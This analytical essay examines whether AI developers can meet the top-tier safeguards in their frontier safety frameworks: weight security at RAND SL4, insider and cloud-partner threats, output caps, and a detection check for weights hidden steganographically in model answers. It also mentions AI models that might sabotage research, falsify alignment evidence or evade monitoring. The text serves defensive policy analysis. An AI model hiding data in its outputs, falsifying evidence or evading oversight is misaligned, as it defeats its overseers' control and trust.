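# Whether AI developers can meet the safeguards required at higher danger tiers

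## Danger tiers and the safeguards they call for

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and which protections should be in place by the time a model has them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed the idea. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

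The frameworks began as voluntary documents and mostly still are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a partial exception because OpenAI wrote it to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI also keeps its older, voluntary framework for the risks it considers most serious.

When developers wrote the early versions of their policies, no model came near the upper tiers, so they could leave the details of those tiers for later. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which carries the heaviest requirements in its policy. Whether a developer can provide the safeguards such a threshold requires is now a practical question.

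### How a framework works

A framework states levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, and pairs them with safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model that has reached a threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI requires protections against misuse and security controls that meet its High standard.

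To apply that requirement, OpenAI puts each new frontier model through automated tests, with certain scores set beforehand as warning signs. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by expert testers. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk, and the group recommends for or against release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

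Each of these steps requires judgement. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it. For example, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the most serious tier of hacking ability in its model Astra, and it tightened its controls before the assessment was complete.

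### Why the weights matter

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model.

Most safeguards against misuse work only while the developer is running the model. Classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, run on the developer's servers, as do the systems that monitor for suspicious accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but a thief can train it to stop refusing at a small fraction of the cost of building the model. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. The frameworks therefore treat the security of the weights as a separate requirement.

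How much theft matters depends on the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard of the time to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the biological danger at the tier this standard covered came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and a universal jailbreak (a method of prompting that defeats a model's refusals across the board) was a likelier route to that than theft. At Anthropic's AI-research tier of the time, the worry was sabotage by a model already working inside the company, which requires no theft. That reasoning is sound for those tiers but weaker for higher ones, where a single well-resourced buyer or government could do great harm with one stolen copy. Anthropic itself now recommends much stronger security at those higher tiers.

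### AI Safety Levels and RAND's security levels

Anthropic built its earlier policies around numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards covering the use of a model and the security of its weights. ASL-2, the baseline, called for ordinary good security and training models to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025, is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It includes classifiers, checks on users exempted from the classifiers, bounties for finding jailbreaks, and tighter security. The security plans on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) include requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights, allowing only approved software on employees' machines, and planting decoy weight files to expose intruders.

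ASL-4 and ASL-5 never received a comparable list. The 2025 editions gave little detail on ASL-4 beyond the aim of protecting weights from state-level attackers, and they barely described ASL-5. Anthropic had committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below, but it dropped that commitment in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive grouped in neat levels. Since the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has used ASLs only to describe protections it already has. For future models, it considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue, and about which attackers. This approach is more flexible, but Anthropic acknowledges that two parties may disagree widely about whether a given argument is good enough.

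For security, the scale that developers borrow comes from RAND, an American research institute, which published it in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attacker that a system at that level should stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them and spend moderate effort on any one target.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
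- SL4: leading state hacking bodies, in most of their standard operations.
- SL5: the most capable states, in most of the operations to which they give top priority.

RAND's standard for SL4 is that a system would likely thwart the operations in question, but for SL5 it is only that the system could plausibly do so. RAND's SL3 is also not equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3, because the SL scale covers only the theft of weights.

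### What the highest tiers call for

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Its central table has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic separates the two because it believes that one developer's restraint cannot keep the total risk low if others do not hold back. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025 and has two tiers, High for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and Critical for abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

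Google DeepMind published version 3.1, the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on April 17. The framework's thresholds are called critical capability levels, and in February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each. Version 3.1 added a lower tier of "tracked" levels and a security standard called 2+, and merged the entries on misalignment with those on AI research. The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged these changes an improvement overall, but found that the framework still relied on the company's internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

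| Developer and threshold | Ability that triggers it | What the developer plans or requires for itself | What it recommends more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams gain no significant power to cause catastrophe; precautions against opportunistic theft |
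| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Stands in for scarce world-leading experts | ASL-3 protections over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers; security roughly at SL4 |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance on AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage with lasting consequences | Publishes its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the AI will not commit such sabotage; no security level |
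| Anthropic: automated research | Replaces the research staff, or AI progress doubles | Experimental security projects, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, outside review | Security roughly at SL4; limits on insiders; a strong case against dangerous goals in the model |
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | High-standard security and protections against misuse | None at this tier |
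| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | The same, plus protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Better policies and tools for cyberdefence |
| OpenAI: High, self-improvement | Equals a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | High-standard security only | None at this tier |
| OpenAI: Critical, all three areas | Novel biological threats, autonomous attacks on hardened systems, or fully automated AI research | No safeguards named: halt development until OpenAI has specified them | Better public policy and pandemic preparedness, for biology |
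| Google DeepMind: automated AI research, as worded in 2025 | Fully automates the work of any Google team improving AI | Review of a safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Security roughly at SL4 |

Anthropic's table lists SL4 in two rows, novel weapons and automated research, both times as a recommendation. None of the company's own plans names a RAND level. The recommendation is also conditional, because Anthropic would base the required security on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime. Two parties inside such a regime would not have to guard their weights against each other. No such regime exists, so the most capable states still count as possible attackers.

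Anthropic counts the automated-research threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, in which the company observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years in succession give 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain. Achieving that in one year is much harder than achieving the 18-fold gain that comes from multiplying nine by two, and doubling each researcher's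 output would not necessarily be enough.

In the July revision, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a process in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate, and it concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize."

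OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement concerns the same process but is set at a different level. It requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A twofold acceleration could put Anthropic over its threshold while leaving OpenAI well short of its own on speed. The two companies could therefore need quite different safeguards even if they reported the same facts.

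OpenAI's Critical tier has the plainest gap. Its three entries list no safeguards and instead require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one, but Astra reached the level before the update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, designated the model Critical in cybersecurity and said in general terms that this level requires safeguards that robustly prevent malicious users from developing new attacks on hardened systems, and safeguards that rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. This specification appeared in an announcement about one model, two days before the model's release, and covered only one of the three areas. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had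 said that the company would revise the framework itself. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on rules for the safety documentation of training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. None of this specifies the missing safeguards for automated research.

The legal document's top tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion of human control. OpenAI promises to take measures appropriate to the risk of such a model and not to release it if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not say here which measures would suffice either. It calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement.

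The upper tiers differ, but their requirements fall into three groups. First, a developer must be able to prevent states from stealing its model weights. Anthropic's table goes only as far as roughly SL4, but its plan for experimental security projects addresses "the world's best-resourced attackers", whom SL5 is meant to stop. Second, a developer must keep control of AI that carries out AI research. It must record and restrict what the models do inside the company, and keep its own people, including the chief executive in Anthropic's version, from using them to cause a catastrophe. Third, it must have good grounds for believing that a very capable model is aligned, even though Anthropic warns that by then AI systems may have produced much of the evidence and may be able to falsify it.

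## What it means for a safeguard to be met

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that the safeguards in its policy, which included protecting model weights from state-level attackers, were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". In February 2026 it wrote that its most demanding safeguards might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action". Anthropic had probably become more pessimistic, but both statements could be true. A company and a government working together over several years might be able to implement a safeguard that one company could not implement alone while trying to keep up with its rivals.

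### Five separate claims

Someone who says that a developer can meet a safeguard may be making any of these claims:

- Possibility: known methods would do the job if someone applied them.
- Independence: one company could do it without a government's help and without its rivals doing the same.
- Cost: the company would accept the price, whether in money, staff, slower research or lost customers.
- Timing: the safeguard would be working before the dangerous model exists.
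- Confirmation: people outside the company could establish that the safeguard works.

Deleting a model's weights prevents anyone from stealing them later. Any company can do this immediately and without outside help, and Anthropic listed it in 2025 as a last resort for a model it could not secure. But the company loses the model, and outsiders cannot be sure that no copy remains. A milder measure is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. Governments have run such networks for decades, but a company that sells its models over the internet would have to give up much of its business or rebuild how it serves customers.

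A company may be unable to meet a safeguard on its own, even with plenty of money. For example, a government can check a job applicant against its intelligence files, but a company cannot buy that access. Some safeguards may not yet be possible for anyone. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic warned that the higher levels might require research breakthroughs, because affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". RAND likewise judged SL5 security not yet possible.

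Work can go well and still finish too late. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with biological weapons, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. That trial measured danger rather than guarding against it, but a security programme that takes two years to build has the same problem.

Whether a developer can meet a safeguard alone is hard to separate from how much it would have to sacrifice, because it can always comply by not building the model. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to protect them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe that commitment as part of the policy until the 2026 rewrite. So when a developer says it can't achieve a safeguard alone, it usually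 means it can't do so while training and releasing models at its competitors' pace, and that claim is partly about what the company is willing to give up.

### ASL-3 in practice

ASL-3 is the highest level that Anthropic has put into effect, so it is the best available test of these claims. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, the company decided to have stronger protections ready for its next leading model. It released that model, Claude Opus 4, under ASL-3 on May 22, 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3, but could no longer rule this out and so treated the model as if it did.

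Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Most followed established practice at other security-conscious organisations, but one, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, was more experimental. Weights are very large files, so a low limit makes theft slow. If they fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them out in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but would need more than eleven days at one megabyte per second, which gives defenders time to notice. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it called these limits preliminary and expected to make them low enough only "over time" that an intruder would struggle to finish before being detected.

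The classifiers were the main safeguard against misuse, and they added what Anthropic called moderate computing costs. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold that requires ASL-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Paid outside testers and other red-teamers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it identified fixes for them.

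This record is good evidence for possibility and independence, because Anthropic built the protections with available methods and needed neither a government nor an agreement with rivals. On cost, Anthropic later wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it gave no figure. One published measure is the share of employees working on security, which the policy anticipated would be 5–10% and which was 5.2% at activation. A year earlier it had been about 8%, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) by Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who follows developers' safety policies. Anthropic was growing quickly, so the number of security staff may well have risen while the share fell. The share is also weak evidence of whether the weights are safe.

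Anthropic did well by one measure of timing, because the protections were in place when the public got the model. But release is too late a point for judging protection against theft, since a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. The 2023 policy accounted for this by requiring the security measures before training and the misuse measures before deployment.

Confirming that a safeguard meets the standard is the weakest point, and it is much weaker for security than for misuse. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the model, so independent researchers can test whether the classifiers stop jailbreaks. Nobody can lawfully test the security of the weights unless Anthropic invites them. The company brought in outside auditors, who suggested important improvements to an early design, and it hires specialists to simulate attacks. But under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive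 and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) made the final decision on whether the safeguards met the standard. The policy also provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures.

Anthropic did not claim "total assurance", and its listed next steps included reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its own controls. ASL-3 was feasible in the sense that Anthropic could set up a serious programme and keep improving it. This does not show that the programme met the standard as written, and the standard changed eight days before the launch.

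### The change on insiders

The earlier wording, which Stein-Perlman quoted in 2024, promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective May 14, 2025, promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all insiders who were "sophisticated" or worked for a state.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, so the exclusion covers the people best placed to steal the weights. The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it doesn't refer to skill. A junior engineer who can request temporary access counts as sophisticated, while a skilled hacker in the sales department who has no such access is classed as a basic risk.

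Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were a likelier route than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft made little difference to the danger. I find no fault with that for amateurs seeking weapons, but the same policy also required ASL-3 security for AI able to automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It didn't require ASL-4 security until models could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Models just short of that threshold would be worth a great deal to a rival or a government, and an employee with access would be an obvious person to bribe or threaten.

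The practical effect may have been smaller than the wording suggests. Anyone at Anthropic who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. These controls hinder a dishonest engineer even if the standard doesn't cover one. The standard also still covers criminal gangs, and a gang that takes over an engineer's laptop still counts as an outside attacker.

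Anthropic described version 2.2 as "a minor revision". The timing gives reason to suspect that the company would have failed to meet the older wording, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic may have met the earlier standard and judged part of it pointless, or it may have noticed a badly drafted clause while preparing for the launch. It explained in the changelog why the narrower scope was enough for the danger, but did not say whether it had met the broader standard.

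### Staff of the cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude from their own data centres, so copies of the weights are on machines that Anthropic does not own. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this put the company in breach of ASL-3, the standard under which it promises a high degree of protection against "corporate espionage teams". If a senior executive at a cloud company ordered such a team to take the weights, the team could walk up to the machines and alter the access logs. Someone with unlimited physical access to a computer can probably extract what is in its memory. Habryka objected that Anthropic was not doing what it had promised in its policy, though he did not think its choice especially reckless. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies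 would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year.

Two people at Anthropic replied with different defences. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that he could not discuss particular partners, but that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. This fits the activation report, in which Anthropic required partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders. Holden Karnofsky answered that the threat was out of scope, because the May change had excluded insiders with access and he counted the cloud companies' staff among them. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their own partners.

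Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counted as an "insider". Habryka had assumed that the excluded group was some 50 to 100 people, and thought that Karnofsky's reading made it 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy's definition covers access to the systems that process weights, a much looser condition. Neither persuaded the other, though Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next edition.

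Habryka's reading of the text is more convincing than Karnofsky's. The footnote that defines the excluded insiders depends on the words "internal employees", and few readers would take that to include an executive at Amazon. Karnofsky's argument about danger is stronger than his reading of the text, because a theft by one of the world's largest companies is an unlikely way for a terrorist to get help with a weapon. ASL-3 security may well have been adequate to the risk and still fallen short of what Anthropic had promised. Clinton's answer could settle the matter in Anthropic's favour, but only for someone allowed to inspect the arrangements with the cloud companies.

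### The promise to define ASL-4

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In particular, it would set out the dangerous abilities and the warning-sign tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that rules for the next model would be ready before anyone needed them. Anthropic dropped this promise in March 2025, less than eight weeks before releasing Claude Opus 4.

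The news site Obsolete reported this at the release in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later added, correctly, that its current policy defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4. It had also assessed Claude Opus 4 and determined that the model did not need ASL-4. But Obsolete was right that the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests and most of the content of the safeguards.

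The word "quietly" is partly fair. Anthropic stated plainly in the changelog at the end of the policy that it had decided not to maintain the commitment. But in the shorter summary on its website, which more people would read, it announced a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, without mentioning the one it replaced.

The loss matters more now than it did then. Under the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress would have required at least ASL-4 security. Had Anthropic written out that standard in time, outsiders could have compared the company's security in November 2026 with a standard that predated the acceleration. A company that leaves a standard blank cannot fail it, and does not have to visibly retreat from it.

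### Meeting a standard by work and by redefinition

A developer can meet a standard by improving its systems or by changing the standard to fit them, and in either case it can truthfully announce that it complies. In May 2025 Anthropic did both within days, putting more than 100 new controls in place and narrowing the list of people those controls had to stop.

When Anthropic restructured its policy in 2026, it wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. It instead separated its own plans from its recommendations. This was more candid, but it left the company without a binding standard at those levels that it could fail to meet.

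Developers can reasonably redefine some standards, because those written before anyone has built the model will contain mistakes, and following mistaken standards would waste effort that could go into better protection. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. Readers may disagree with the new interval, but they know that the company missed the old deadline, by how much, and why it wanted a change. Publishing a dated assessment under the old wording together with the new wording would likewise have cleared up most of the argument over insiders.

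Anthropic's 2025 policy set stopping most "opportunistic attackers" as the security standard for ASL-2. The current edition recommends that developers whose models help with known chemical or biological weapons take precautions against "opportunistic theft". That wording is close to the old ASL-2 standard, though this danger used to require ASL-3. Anthropic still plans to keep its protections at ASL-3 or better, so its own security has not necessarily weakened, but a competitor could follow the recommendation with weaker security than Anthropic once required of itself. Anthropic now also says that it will strive not to lower the goals in its published safety roadmap merely because it cannot reach them. That promise is useful, but it depends on Anthropic's account of its own motives.

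More precise standards would solve only part of the problem. Stein-Perlman at first objected that the 2024 version of ASL-3 security was too vague to bind a company that did not already care about the danger. Another commenter replied that the new text was clearer about which attackers a developer must stop and how it should check its defences. Stein-Perlman later concluded that a fixed list of controls would waste resources, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter most, and that a strong version of the looser approach needs outside auditors. I think that is right. A standard that names the attackers can still apply when technology changes, but an outsider cannot tell from the text whether a developer's defences would stop them.

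An auditor would therefore need access to the systems, permission to attack them, and freedom to publish a verdict under both the old and new wording whenever the standard changes. Anthropic's current policy requires less. The company must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report, its periodic public assessment of its models' dangers, if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information important to judging the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and may publish their disagreements, including any about what the company withheld. They must judge the report's evidence and reasoning, but they are not required to test the controls themselves.

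## Security against routine state hacking, RAND SL4

Of the required safeguards, protecting the model weights has the most detailed public standard. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security officials and 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies. It describes five grades of attacker, estimates which methods of theft each could carry out, and lists the protections a developer would need against each grade.

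### The attacker behind the definition

A system at SL4 would likely stop most standard operations by leading state hacking organizations. RAND describes such an operation as roughly 100 people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. They have experience in hacking, recruiting informants, physical operations and other relevant fields, and can draw on the state's existing infrastructure, legal protection and power to intercept communications. The strongest outside attackers at SL3 are about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions and extends RAND's scale from model weights to research ideas.

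RAND estimates that the top countries can each run more than 100 operations of this size a year, so a state can afford to try to steal an AI model even if AI is not among its priorities. The $10 million covers only what the state spends on that one operation, not the tools it already has. A flaw in a popular web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it on another target at little extra cost.

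A developer at SL4 could still lose its weights, because the words "likely" and "most" in the level's definition allow for some failures. If, for illustration, each operation had a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in five independent operations would be about 41%.

RAND lists 38 methods, in nine categories, that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. Some are familiar, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribery, tampered-with components from a supplier, or the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods. Eight are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A developer has to defend against every method within its attacker's reach, because strong passwords don't help if an employee takes a bribe, and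 guarding one server doesn't protect a second copy of the weights on an unguarded server.

### What SL4 adds to SL3

Under SL3, even authorised employees can work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard or on an isolated network, and at most 20 people can make full copies. SL4 keeps these restrictions and adds protection against attackers who may know of flaws in any of the software involved. RAND expects states to hold many zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. SL4 therefore doesn't rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

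Isolation is the most basic of the new measures. The developer keeps weights only on single machines or in whole data centres that are physically separate from everything else, with a few closely managed connections. A hacker who gets into the office network then has no direct path to the weights. Researchers can no longer load a model onto whatever machine is free. The commercial cost may be larger, because RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet this requirement, although a more specialised service might. At the least, the developer's hardware would need its own room. Anthropic, which sells Claude through three cloud companies, would have to renegotiate how they house the model.

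Every connection into a protected setup must also pass through a simple, specialised device that can't run arbitrary code. The device accepts only requests for answers from the model and, if necessary, requests for training. This prevents an attacker from taking over an ordinary computer at the boundary and using it to fetch the weights. A researcher who wants to query the model in a new way may have to wait while engineers change the device.

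Confidential computing also protects the weights, while the model is running. An ordinary computer decrypts data before working on it, so anyone who controls the machine can read the data from its memory. Confidential computing does this work in a protected area of the chip, which holds the key and runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights and outputs only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this measure is important. But in mid-2024, the versions for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, were not ready for production and did not protect against someone with physical access.

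Confidential computing suits a finished product better than research, where people change the code many times a day. Restricting access to the weights causes problems even at SL3, because popular tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) need full access to them. Interpretability is also one way to look for signs of misalignment, so a developer that locks down its weights without rebuilding these tools could find it harder to meet the requirement for evidence of alignment.

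Several measures make it harder to bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. Employees with direct access to the weights go through a programme like the one the US government uses for its most sensitive posts, with some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The company vets its investors, keeps third parties away from the weights and bans phones near the protected machines. These measures also slow hiring and make the workplace less pleasant.

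Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours for review. This delay stops an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. It also delays urgent repairs by at least a day.

To guard against tampered products, the developer audits its hardware and allows only approved programs to run. RAND says popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because each depends on so many other pieces of software. The developer would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or write its own. RAND also calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap, and a company that buys them from someone else can't easily close it.

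SL4 raises the number of independent layers of defence from two to four. Each layer must hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had a 1 in 10 chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 1 in 100 with two layers and 1 in 10,000 with four. That calculation works only if the layers are independent. A single zero-day may defeat two layers that run on the same operating system.

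All this needs more staff. Under RAND's SL3, a developer's security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At SL4 it has about 100 or more. At least ten have hands-on experience of capable state hackers, and some can find important zero-days. The team can veto decisions about products and networks. It hires outside testers with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services, and it runs software inside the protected setup that constantly tries to get data out. These tests could help confirm that the defenses work, which written policies can't do.

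RAND offers these lists as estimates, and its experts disagreed more about SL4 than about the lower levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They argued most over measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. A developer could reasonably replace a listed measure and still reach SL4, but it would need good evidence that the substitute works.

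### Limiting outgoing data

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already limit outgoing data, and how much this helps depends on how low the limit is. If the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, copying them out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

At SL4, the developer would enforce the limit on outgoing data in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more, so an intruder who controls all the software still couldn't raise it. RAND gives 5% of the size of the weights per year as an example of a suitable cap, at which a full copy would take 20 years. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 12,700 bits per second, which is slower than most dial-up modems of the 1990s.

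A thief may not need a full copy, though. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but models still work decently with 4 bits per weight, which would shrink a one-terabyte model to 250 gigabytes. Many large models also consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which are active at a time, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities.

| Speed limit | Full copy (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit copy (62.5 GB) |
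|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 5% of full size per year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

RAND therefore recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, which would lower the cap in this example to 5 gigabytes a year.

Such a cap is realistic for machines that only store weights, and perhaps for many research machines, because people read slowly. It is much harder to apply to machines that serve customers, because companies that run models for the public often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. A service that sends out 200 gigabytes a day would use up an annual allowance of 50 gigabytes in six hours.

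A developer could divide the service among many protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. Together, 10,000 setups would have an allowance of 500 terabytes a year, enough for a large business. But an attacker who controlled every setup could take a different piece of the weights from each and assemble the whole model in under 18 hours. Separate caps help only if the attacker can't compromise most of the setups at once, which is doubtful when they all run the same software.

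RAND's experts had a heated debate about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The two sides may have had different systems in mind. A low cap could protect a research cluster well, but a popular chatbot needs another way to keep its weights from being sent out along with its answers.

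Even a perfect cap on data would not protect the company's research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can pass on a valuable idea in a brief conversation. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned the company's methods could build a similar model without stealing any weights.

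### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a check for traffic that a developer can't cap so tightly. One author works at Anthropic. The paper assumes that an intruder controls the server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to an accomplice.

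An intruder can hide data this way because a language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. An intruder who controls that choice can encode data by letting one plausible word stand for 0 and another for 1. The answer still reads normally, so filters that look for strange text may miss the hidden data.

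The check works because the software generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the process and get almost the same answer. The developer records all three along with each answer, and a separate, trusted server repeats a random sample of the work. This takes less computation than writing the answers, because the server can process a finished answer all at once, typically with three to ten times the throughput. If the original server made its own choices instead of using the seed, its words will not match.

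A few tokens differ even when nobody has interfered. Computers round numbers as they add them, and a busy chip may add them in a different order from an idle one, which slightly changes the total. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the software picks. A developer that ignored every mismatch would let the intruder hide a lot of data in them. In a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, for example, each freely chosen token can carry 17 bits.

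Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely it is that rounding alone would have produced each token, and flag the unlikely ones. An intruder who wants to avoid detection can then hide data only in the near-ties. They tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, an undetected intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data. If a company sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

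The paper gives two rates of false alarms, below 1% in the summary and 0.01% in the list of contributions. For a security team checking a million honest items, the first rate could mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second 100.

At the same rate, a 4-bit copy would take only 50 days to steal, rather than 200. An intruder limited to 0.5% of a terabyte a day could remove about 1.8 terabytes in a year, roughly 36 times what RAND's example cap allows. State hackers often stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. The check makes a quick theft much harder and gives defenders more time to find the intruder by other means, but it is probably not enough by itself against a patient state.

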